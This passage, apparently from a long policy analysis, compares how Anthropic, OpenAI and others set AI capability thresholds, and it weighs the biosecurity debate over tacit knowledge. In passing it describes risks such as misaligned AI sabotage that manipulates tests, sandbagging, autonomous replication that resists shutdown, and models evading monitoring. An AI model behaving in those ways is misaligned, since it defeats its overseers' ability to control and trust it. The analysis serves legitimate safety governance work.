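Suppose a team has to overcome four barriers, with a 0.1 chance of overcoming the one that requires a leading specialist and a 0.5 chance of overcoming each of the other three. Its chance of overall success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. A model that substitutes for much of the specialist's knowledge might raise the 0.1 to 0.4, for a total of 5%. Another model might leave the 0.1 unchanged but raise each of the other chances to 0.8, for a total of 5.12%. The two models add almost the same risk, but only the one that substitutes for the specialist could count towards CB-2.

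Anthropic's focus makes more sense if the team has almost no chance of doing the specialist's part of the work without a specialist. If that chance were 0.1%, even perfect help with everything else could not raise the overall chance of success above 0.1%. The question is therefore how much a good team can achieve without one of the few leading experts. Mowshowitz's example of a well-funded state is a thought experiment, so it does not settle this.

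Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to this reasoning for weapons than for other dangers from AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, he allows that weapons production may have a fixed set of bottlenecks that a company could list and check. He thinks it is reasonable to treat AI removing the barrier of scarce expertise as the main scenario, but worries about ignoring other scenarios. A threshold that named several barriers would address much of this objection, as would a threat simulation, which could reveal help from AI that a test of specialist knowledge missed.

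Another critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, also argues that Anthropic raised the threshold. Anthropic had relied partly on its finding that Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, a model it had already assessed. The critique questions Anthropic's decision to do without new evaluations, since the threshold had just changed and Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological evaluations. Anthropic discounted those two results.

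If tests follow thresholds, a new threshold should prompt the company to reconsider its tests. Anthropic introduced an automated test for CB-2 in the Opus 4.8 system card, two days after the revision took effect. In its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examined Anthropic's later conclusion that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, MCNAIR wrote that it knew of no newer automated test. This does not show that Anthropic's testing stopped developing, because the company also used evaluations run by people for that decision.

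### Moving a threshold as models approach it

Mowshowitz has a wider complaint about every leading AI company. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would amend the threshold or find another way to disregard it. He also expects that a company would act if a model seemed dangerous without technically crossing a threshold. He thinks the companies' judgement has mostly been good so far, but that a company should keep a commitment it made in advance even if it no longer thinks the commitment is necessary.

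He accepts that companies need some freedom to loosen their rules, because a rule that nobody could loosen would have to be lax from the start. But he wants them to meet a much higher standard of evidence, especially when a decision is pending. Anthropic can reply that it always planned to make revisions. In March 2025 it committed to re-evaluating its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

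The timing of the CB-2 revision, just before the release of Opus 4.8, is weak evidence that Anthropic made the change to help that model, though it looks awkward. Anthropic had already assessed the more capable Mythos Preview under the old wording, so a revision would have made little difference to Opus 4.8. It was more likely to help later, stronger models such as Mythos 5.

In the same period, two changes made Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research harder to cross. In April 2026, Anthropic required AI progress to run at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. By July, Anthropic had added the comparison with its fastest sustained rate, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend also had to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could lead" there.

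Anthropic had written in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its earlier threshold for automated research. One would expect this sequence if Mowshowitz's complaint were right, but also if a company understood a danger better as it came closer. Mowshowitz himself finds the new research wording acceptable, though hard to parse.

Judging new models against both the old and the new wording for a time could help distinguish the two explanations. Mowshowitz similarly asked Anthropic to say openly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old CB-2 threshold but not the new one, though he understood that it did not. A company that had only clarified its meaning would lose little by making such comparisons.

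### The threat model in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives the threat model behind CB-2. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reasons that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons, so AI would help them little with those but might help more with novel ones. The company anticipates damage at least ten times that of COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible.

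Anthropic then estimates the likelihood in stages. It puts the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the total for ten such actors.

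The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By the same arithmetic, a 0.2% yearly chance of an event ten times worse would mean twice as much expected damage. Mowshowitz considers several of the estimates too low, particularly the one for accidental release.

Anthropic starts with the size of a catastrophe and works back to the people who might cause it, which is good evidence that it did not derive CB-2 from an available test. This reasoning also explains why CB-2 concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. However, the old wording matched the severity in this threat model more closely. Anthropic expects harm far beyond COVID-19 but now sets the floor at harm comparable to it, so the threshold is more cautious than the scenario behind it.

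The explanation is less persuasive on Mowshowitz's main objection. In Anthropic's calculation, any help that raised an attempt's chance of success from 5% to 10% would double the risk, whether the model replaced a leading specialist or removed several smaller obstacles. Mowshowitz makes a related point when he asks whether the chance of success does not itself depend on how much AI helps. The threat model is therefore a reason to worry about scarce expertise, but not a reason to set a threshold that counts nothing else. It also does not address his complaint about moving thresholds, because it does not explain why Anthropic changed the wording when it did.

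## The case that measurability decides what gets a threshold

Anthropic's reasoning about novel weapons concerns a danger it had already decided to track. The evidence that measurability matters is stronger at the earlier stage, when a company chooses which dangers will get a threshold. OpenAI has made measurability a formal condition for getting one.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets capability thresholds only in its Tracked Categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

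- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm above the framework's severity floor.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the same actor could not bring about the outcome on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
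- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

Four of these criteria concern the harm and what AI adds to it, while the second concerns the state of testing. Because a risk must meet all five, it could be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still have no threshold because OpenAI could not test for it.

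OpenAI's measurability requirement can exclude a severe danger that has no good test, but a good test cannot qualify a mild danger, because the danger must also be severe. The test does not have to exist yet, as long as OpenAI could construct one. Measurement plays a weaker role here than in xAI's framework, where a benchmark score is itself the limit.

Some dangers that fail the criteria become Research Categories. OpenAI lists five: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It puts capabilities there either because they need more research and threat modelling "before they can be rigorously measured", or because they do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

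For these categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve its measurements and publish summaries where it can. It sets no High or Critical level for them, so no predefined level of ability obliges it to hold back a model. Long-range autonomy, for example, can still require OpenAI to report on its safeguards against misalignment if the model has also reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

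OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Both descriptions are accurate, so the reasons for each exclusion matter more than how many there were.

Other companies do not state such a condition. Google DeepMind (2025) says it designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the company's criteria for choosing threat models, and measurability is not among them. Anthropic looks for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI, and scenarios that are credible when compared with history. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and it favours prevention more when early warning signs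 would be harder to get.

A danger that is hard to test for will often give little early warning, so the difficulty of testing could exclude it from tracking at OpenAI but raise its priority at Anthropic. Suppose one danger has an expected harm of 100 units and no usable test, while another has an expected harm of 5 and a good test. If both meet the other criteria, OpenAI would track only the second, but the first would rank higher under Anthropic's criteria.

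### The automated-research threshold

Even without such a criterion, measurability has affected Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The threshold covers several fields, but Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess".

The narrowing also affects the threshold itself. Both of Anthropic's conditions for treating it as crossed concern AI research, and the company gives none for the other fields. A model that automated only weapons research would fit the threshold's general description but meet neither condition.

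Anthropic's other reason is that faster AI research could bring on the threats in the other fields. This concern about harm would justify testing AI research first even if every field were equally easy to assess, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the other fields untested. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of its models automating research in any field to be very low, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

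Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold into a lower level, the full automation of entry-level AI research, and a higher one, dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower level required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its new policy had only one threshold for automated research, close to the old higher level.

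If ease of measurement had decided which level to keep, Anthropic would probably have kept the lower one, because tests can imitate a junior researcher's tasks more easily than they can measure the pace of a whole field. But Anthropic also dropped the level just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached it, which looks convenient. The lower level had required Anthropic to show how it was handling the risk of misaligned models, and the new policy covers that risk with a separate threshold, which partly answers this concern.

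Anthropic first defined the new threshold as the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers noted that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, which differ because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

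In the April wording, Anthropic chose a meaning that is harder to test than productivity. A company can measure productivity by comparing staff working with and without a model. To apply the April wording, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold should not count cases where AI progress holds steady or slows down, even if it is still much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. If AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes, the best guess may be that progress will continue at the same pace. Anthropic therefore added the comparison with the fastest sustained rate of the past.

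The wording matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that AI progressed at 8 units a year in 2018–2024, and that its fastest sustained rate before significant help from AI was 10. Suppose also that progress would now have slowed to 5 units a year without such help, but AI keeps it at 10.

| Version | What Anthropic compares progress with | Rate needed | Crossed at 10 units a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
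| February 2026 | The pace of 2018–2024 | 16 | No |
| April 2026 | The expected pace without significant help from AI | 10 | Yes, if the trend could lead to more acceleration |
| July 2026 | Both the expected pace and the fastest earlier pace | 20 | No |

The July wording makes the threshold harder to cross, but it also makes it easier to show that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic can now rule out dramatic acceleration by showing that progress is below 20 units a year, and doesn't have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. The company's stated reason for the change concerns the danger it wants to detect, but the change also lets it rely less on a figure it cannot observe.

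Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into conditions someone could check. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability. Anthropic has nevertheless kept the threshold rather than switch to one it could test.

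### Severity and ease of measurement compared

The table below lists dangers that companies have excluded, downgraded, or defined broadly but tested narrowly, plus two for comparison. The ratings of severity and ease of testing are rough judgments, while the decisions and reasons come from the companies.

| Danger | Severity | Ease of testing | Decision | Reason given | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
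| Nuclear weapons, OpenAI | Very high | Low | Research Category | Full study requires classified information | Measurability |
| Radiological weapons, OpenAI | Lower than nuclear | Low | Research Category | Related to its work on nuclear risks | Either |
| Autonomous replication, OpenAI | High by definition | Low to medium | Research Category | Threat model not mature enough | Partly measurability |
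| Autonomous replication, Anthropic | Low at the level first chosen | Medium | Replaced by a checkpoint | Level did not need stronger safeguards | Severity |
| Persuasion, OpenAI | Disputed | Medium | Removed | Outside the framework's focus on severe harm | Mostly severity |
| Cyberattacks, Anthropic | High | High | Left out of the main table | General criteria only | Severity |
| Cyberattacks, OpenAI | High | High | Tracked | AI could automate and scale attacks | Either |
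| Sabotage by misaligned AI, Anthropic | Very high | Low | Has a threshold | Impact close to that of the gravest risks | Severity |
| Research outside AI, Anthropic | High | Low | Described but not tested | AI research is easier to assess and could bring on the other threats | Both |

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a severe danger without a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a Research Category and gave neither a threshold. It said nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, and it used that difference to decide which to study first.

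OpenAI explains that making a working nuclear weapon takes extensive, classified expertise, and that legal controls prevent anyone from studying the subject fully outside a classified setting. This reason concerns measurability. But OpenAI also mentions large physical barriers, including access to materials and specialised equipment. If these are the bottleneck, AI would add little risk, and nuclear weapons might fail the plausibility criterion as well as the measurability one. OpenAI does not specify which criterion it applied.

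Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all include nuclear weapons in thresholds that also cover chemical and biological ones. Secrecy may prevent a company from testing for the nuclear danger thoroughly, but it does not prevent it from writing a threshold. OpenAI has no such threshold, probably because it insists on measurement. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons, and plans to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

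### Autonomous replication and sabotage

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. OpenAI and Anthropic both downgraded it, for different reasons.

OpenAI used to track autonomous replication as part of a broader category, Model Autonomy. In 2025, it split that category into three, kept tracking self-improvement, and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its Research Categories. OpenAI defines autonomous replication as behaviour that amounts to severe harm, so it cannot have downgraded the ability for being too mild. It says the threat models for the two downgraded abilities were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. That reason sounds closer to the plausibility criterion than to the measurability one, although a company without a mature threat model would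 also struggle to design a test. OpenAI expects to track autonomous replication again as the work advances.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a threshold in its safety policy with a checkpoint. Reaching a checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally wanted "to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. It later concluded that abilities at the level it had chosen did not call for stronger safeguards.

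This explanation supports both sides. Anthropic set the original threshold before it had a clear threat model, which is what critics suspect companies of doing. But it downgraded the threshold because the danger seemed too mild, even though it already had tests for autonomous work. If measurability had been decisive, Anthropic would have had little reason to downgrade it.

Sabotage by a misaligned AI system is even harder to test for, since a capable system might notice the test and manipulate the results. Anthropic has a threshold for it anyway. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of autonomous action and subterfuge, so that they could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic gives the example of sabotage that would raise the likelihood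 of such a catastrophe by at least 50%, and considers the potential impact almost as large as that of the catastrophe.

Anthropic avoids part of the testing problem by including how people use a system. A company can directly check how much access a system has and how heavily its staff rely on it, even if it cannot reliably test how well the system deceives. The standard of evidence is also low, since the sabotage only has to be plausible. But Anthropic promises less in response than it does for weapons. GovAI notes that the company commits to describing its models' capabilities and its own monitoring practices, while the weapons thresholds call for specific protections. OpenAI placed the related ability to undermine safeguards in a Research Category, though it can still require stronger evidence for a model's safeguards.

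### Persuasion and the definition of severe harm

Persuasion is better evidence for the companies' side, because a lack of tests cannot by itself explain OpenAI's decision to stop specifically evaluating it. OpenAI had already been testing for persuasion, and its recent models had reached the "medium" level when it stopped, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

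Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said its framework focuses on risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It said it would handle the problem through usage rules, investigations of influence operations, and work with legislators and other companies.

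The timing is also consistent with a less favourable explanation, that OpenAI dropped the category to remove a limit later models might have reached. On the old framework's four-level scale, "medium" was one level below "high". But OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from the whole framework at the same time, and said they had played no practical part in its work.

Measurability may also have influenced thresholds through OpenAI's definition of severity, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A persuasion campaign that changed the result of an election or destroyed trust in it might do great harm without causing a countable number of deaths or an agreed financial loss. The harm also tends to build up gradually, so it is less likely to meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. OpenAI may therefore be right that persuasion falls outside its definition, but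 the definition favours harms that are easy to count.

### Cyberattacks

Cyber ability is much easier to test than practical laboratory skill, because a program can often check whether a model has exploited a flaw in a practice system. If companies simply followed the available tests, they would all have a cyber threshold, but Anthropic has none in its main table.

In his review of the August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. His concern became more pressing that month, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

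The severity argument is consistent with Anthropic's general approach. Its *Risk Report* gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have done less damage in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic may have ranked cyberattacks lower because, although common, they have rarely killed many people. But models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks might be a specific reason to expect that to change.

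Anthropic does cover cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's Senate Bill 53, which sets capability tiers for cyber offence as well as for weapons and loss of control. The law covers much smaller harms than Anthropic's main policy does. Cyber tests are no harder to run for one document than for the other, so measurability cannot explain the difference. Either the law's lower minimum for harm or the legal requirement itself could explain it.

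The severity explanation has a weakness too. In a proposal for legislation published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk that the most advanced developers should have to test for. The company evidently considers the danger serious enough for a law, so it is harder to justify leaving cyber operations out of its voluntary policy on grounds of severity.

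### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The company's Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for manipulation or nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, so its wider coverage probably reflects the law and the lower severity floor more than any improvement in testing.

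The amount of detail varies greatly between these risks:

| Risk | Tiers of capability | How settled they are |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | OpenAI calls them measurable and uses them for decisions |
| Chemical and biological threats | Three | Upper two match the Preparedness Framework closely |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | None that mentions them specifically | OpenAI is still researching threat models |
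| Loss of control | Three | Exploratory, except for self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | None | The whole approach is exploratory |

OpenAI's tiers are most definite where its tests are best. This order does not follow severity, since loss of control and nuclear war could be at least as destructive as a cyberattack. A law can require a company to cover a risk, but the company still has to decide how precisely to describe the danger, and measurability seems to have had a large effect on that decision.

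Loss of control is a partial exception. At OpenAI's second tier for this risk, a model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across several kinds of evaluation. At the third, it surpasses leading experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping human control. OpenAI defined these tiers even though a model that reached either one could defeat the tests for it.

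OpenAI's explanation of how it treats manipulation has changed. In 2025 it said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. In 2026 it says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release may address the risk better than tests before release. The second explanation is mainly about measurement. It is reasonable because an influence operation depends on how many accounts spread a message and who sees it, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

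But a company can set a threshold for manipulation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, includes harmful manipulation and loss of control in its appendix of capability thresholds.

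## Why biosecurity specialists disagree about the thresholds

Most frameworks have a threshold for helping people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. A model that crosses it makes severe harm more likely only if these people currently lack knowledge and the model can supply it. Biosecurity specialists disagree about both points. Some think companies warn of danger too early, because models provide information and information was never the main obstacle. Others think companies warn too late, because they overestimate how much the need for tacit knowledge holds people back.

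### Why instructions may not be enough

The argument that the alarm comes too early rests on the history of weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, concluded that a programme could gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depended on intangible factors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book of the same name draws on extensive interviews with former US and Soviet weapons scientists, and describes weapons development as slow, expensive and rarely as successful as its sponsors expected.

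In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument to AI. She writes that since the 1980s, people have expected each new biological technology to let untrained people do what once took experts. She thinks they overrate explicit knowledge, which can be written down, and underrate the tacit knowledge that experts use but can't record.

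In one Soviet case, the institute that had designed a weapon sent extensive written instructions to a second facility, but the staff there could not reproduce the work until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even with that help, the staff needed three more years to adapt the process to their own equipment, skills and surroundings. If employees of a state programme could not work from instructions alone, a novice seems unlikely to be able to. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because a chatbot, unlike a document, can answer questions.

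Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that much of the relevant knowledge is held by teams and organisations rather than individuals. A team develops communal knowledge that no single member fully has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations hold further knowledge in their habits and in the way they arrange work. She thinks anyone who wants to repeat or adapt earlier work needs all of this.

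In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she adds that secrecy makes the problem worse. Leaders of a covert programme divide the work so that few people know what the others are doing, and they often value loyalty above competence, both of which obstruct learning. Her interviewer wondered whether past groups had just been badly run, in which case a better manager might succeed. She replied that the need for secrecy would push even competent scientists towards the same habits.

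The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of her book, lists five main influences on scientific progress: the purpose of the work, its quality, knowledgeable researchers, organisation and culture, and outside influences. A model that answers questions well mainly affects how knowledgeable the researchers are.

Her article does not discuss particular companies' thresholds, but her argument is strongest against thresholds that a model can cross without helping anyone deploy a weapon, such as OpenAI's High. Anthropic's and Amazon's thresholds include deployment, so her objection to them would be that the companies' tests cover less than the thresholds do.

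She would probably object to CB-2 for a different reason. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace a leading specialist, but if a team's knowledge is more than the sum of what its members know, replacing one specialist might not be enough. In that case, a model could cross CB-2 without making a weapon much more likely, which is the opposite of Mowshowitz's worry that a model could be dangerous without crossing it.

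### The view from 2024

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by reviewing the research on AI instead of the history of weapons. They described access to information as one part of a chain that also includes materials, specialised skills and laboratories. They knew of no study that had measured how better information from a chatbot affected the rest of the chain. They therefore recommended "whole-chain risk analysis" in place of tests that measure only a model's knowledge of biology.

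They judged that the AI models of 2024 posed a future risk rather than an immediate one. That judgement does not apply to the much stronger models of 2026, and they warned readers not to take it as a dismissal of the danger. Their point about the chain still applies, because a better test score does not show what happens in the rest of the process.

Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose own framework has no capability thresholds. That is a reason to read the paper's policy advice with some care, but it does not fully explain the position. Most of the other authors came from universities and research institutes, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had made a similar argument about earlier technologies.

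Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that exaggerated threat assessments can hold back useful medical research and lead governments to spend money on ineffective programmes, as she says they did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. She would focus on making it harder for covert programmes to acquire expertise and fit their work together, for example through export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. She accepts that AI could be dangerous, but wants any regulation to be based on observing what scientists can actually do with it.

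### Why relying on tacit knowledge may be a mistake

The opposite criticism is that companies may be wrong to take reassurance from the importance of tacit knowledge. In 2024, for example, OpenAI rated the risk from two of its models as limited, partly because it thought they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that such reasoning may create "a false sense of security".

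Brent and McKelvey offer two kinds of evidence. One is a case study of a Norwegian extremist without formal scientific training who taught himself complex technical work before his attack in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, he relied heavily on online sources but also had to make choices and solve problems they did not cover. Brent and McKelvey conclude that persistence and accessible information can sometimes replace formal expertise.

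For their other evidence, Brent and McKelvey asked three AI models from 2024 about a demanding task in virology and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that these models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Neither kind of evidence proves this conclusion. The extremist worked with explosives, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are much less predictable than other weapons materials. One success also shows only that something is possible, not how often people would fail at it. The conversations show that a model can give good guidance, but they don't show that a novice could follow it successfully.

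The case study also complicates the argument for a threshold based on uplift. The extremist succeeded without AI, which suggests that determined people needed it less than one might think, and a model can add less if the barrier was already weak. Brent and McKelvey can reply that he was unusually persistent, and that a model could help many people who would otherwise have given up. That is plausible, but a single case cannot show how many people a model would help.

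### Whether companies set the bar too high

*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that companies now become concerned only when a model scores higher on tests than a real virologist would, even though a real virologist has enough skill to cause serious harm.

Suppose that virologists average 40% on a test, the latest model scores 55%, and the company will treat a model as dangerous only if it scores at least 70%. The company would classify its model as safe even though it outscores the average virologist, and most virologists would also score below the threshold.

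This objection is strong if the company wants to know whether a model can replace an expert's advice, but weaker if it wants to know whether a novice with the model is as dangerous as an expert. A virologist has practical skills and laboratory access as well as knowledge, so a model that matched one on a written test would still lack much of what makes the virologist capable. A company could reasonably ask for a higher score to allow for this, but it would need to explain how much higher and why. The objection also concerns the scores that companies use to interpret tests, not the wording of their capability thresholds.

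The commentary also argues that if AI models gave all their users an expert's skills, the chance that someone would misuse those skills would rise by orders of magnitude. It estimates that a few hundred virologists have trained in the top programmes, while hundreds of millions of people use AI models.

The size of the effect depends on how likely a novice is to succeed. Suppose that one person in 10 million would attempt an attack if they thought they could carry it out. The expected number of attempts is 0.00005 among 500 experts and 30 among 300 million novices who use a model. If the experts always succeeded and the novices succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, the novices would still have 60 times as many expected successes (0.003 against 0.00005). The novices would add less risk than the experts only if their chance of success were below about 1 in 600,000.

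These figures are invented, but they show why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has to argue that novices' chance of success is extremely small, not just low, or that very few of them are willing to try.

Very few people may be willing to attempt a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article based on interviews with specialists, notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedicine PhDs a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, agreed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that few people want to cause such harm, but warned against treating a low number as zero.

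### What counts as tacit knowledge

Part of the dispute is about the definition of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that Brent and McKelvey use the term for knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, so knowledge stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. They propose breaking a technical project into separate abilities and checking whether a model can describe each one. Each ability it can describe then makes the tacit part smaller.

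Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. She accepts that scientists can put some of it into words, especially when they work together. But she thinks other parts cannot be separated out and put into words, because people may not know they have them or may have them only as a team.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that worked with xAI, suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge "tacit" because they need years of practice to connect its many scattered pieces. A model can connect them without that practice, so it might do well at tasks that seem to require experience.

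*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study outside biology, reports that models can work out the reasoning behind experts' decisions from examples and explain it to novices, even when the experts struggle to explain it themselves. This is some evidence that knowledge need not stay tacit just because its owner cannot express it. But the method needs examples of what experts did, and secret programmes that closed decades ago have left few public examples. The paper also does not show that a novice can acquire a physical skill by reading about it.

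Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, treat such physical skill as a separate kind of tacit knowledge, which they call somatic. They agree with sceptics that written tests largely miss it, but think sceptics may overstate its importance, because expert virologists do not seem to regard it as much more important than other obstacles. This distinction removes some of the disagreement, since a model may be able to supply much of the knowledge that experts use to diagnose a problem but little of their manual skill or a team's experience.

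### Whether a model can replace experience

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a model's advice would be enough for novices, because they cannot tell when it is wrong, even correct advice does not give them laboratory skills, and adapting it to local conditions takes experience. She expects AI to be more useful to experts, who can judge its suggestions but would still have to check them in the laboratory.

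Moulange thinks recent tests have resolved part of this. Models have outperformed virologists on practical troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities, which he takes as proof that the barrier is not permanent. He concedes that physical skills are hard to test this way. Asked why the results had not persuaded everyone, he said some biosecurity experts had not heard of them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept the test results and keep her position. The tests measure whether a model can identify a problem from a description, but she argues that a novice may not notice the problem, describe it properly or carry out the solution. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) cites her work on the importance of expertise and argues that models may be making expertise less of a barrier. However, its participants worked on computers, not in a laboratory.

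Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) responds directly to the objection, arguing that a model, unlike a website, can help with difficulties as they arise. It also mentions an eight-person laboratory pilot in which novices did surprisingly well at basic tasks with or without Anthropic's model. Anthropic took this to suggest that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people think. But experience should matter least for basic tasks, and the model made no measurable difference.

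Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed for *Tacit Knowledge* thought that general-purpose laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. She still regards tacit knowledge as a real barrier today for people without mentors or years of practice. A reader who reported laboratory experience replied that Olvera had exaggerated how much skill the work takes.

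Olvera mainly worries that companies may be testing the wrong thing. If they test only for written knowledge, they will overestimate the danger while the practical barrier holds, and the same test won't warn them when that barrier starts to weaken, which could happen in a few years.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of questions about hazardous knowledge, defends testing knowledge even if it is not the main bottleneck. It predicts that other bottlenecks will weaken as laboratories become more automated. It also argues that knowledge of more dangerous threats could increase the expected damage even if the chance of success stayed the same. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of why programmes fail does not rebut this second argument, which is about severity. However, the argument depends on some actors being able to succeed, so it is more relevant to capable groups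 than to novices.

### Which actor to worry about

Much of the disagreement disappears once the specialists say which group of people they have in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that an assessment should start from what people already know. A group with no relevant background might find the learning curve impossibly steep. Civilian biologists would start with more knowledge but might still need years. Former weapons scientists would find it easier to recover old skills than to learn new ones.

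Her interviewer added that a tool matters most to people who could succeed with it but not without it. A model adds little for someone who can already do the work or who would fail even with its help. The group in between changes as models improve.

The table compares three broad groups. The thresholds are those quoted earlier, and some cover more than one group.

| Actor | Why a model might not be enough | Why a model might still matter | Examples of thresholds |
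|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Cannot judge advice or apply it reliably | There are very many potential users | Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High |
| Trained scientist | Lacks experience of weapons work and may lack a team | Can judge advice and has laboratory skills | OpenAI's Critical, Microsoft's High |
| Funded team | Secrecy makes it harder to learn and work together | May already have money, equipment and some expertise | Anthropic's CB-2, Meta's second and third outcomes |

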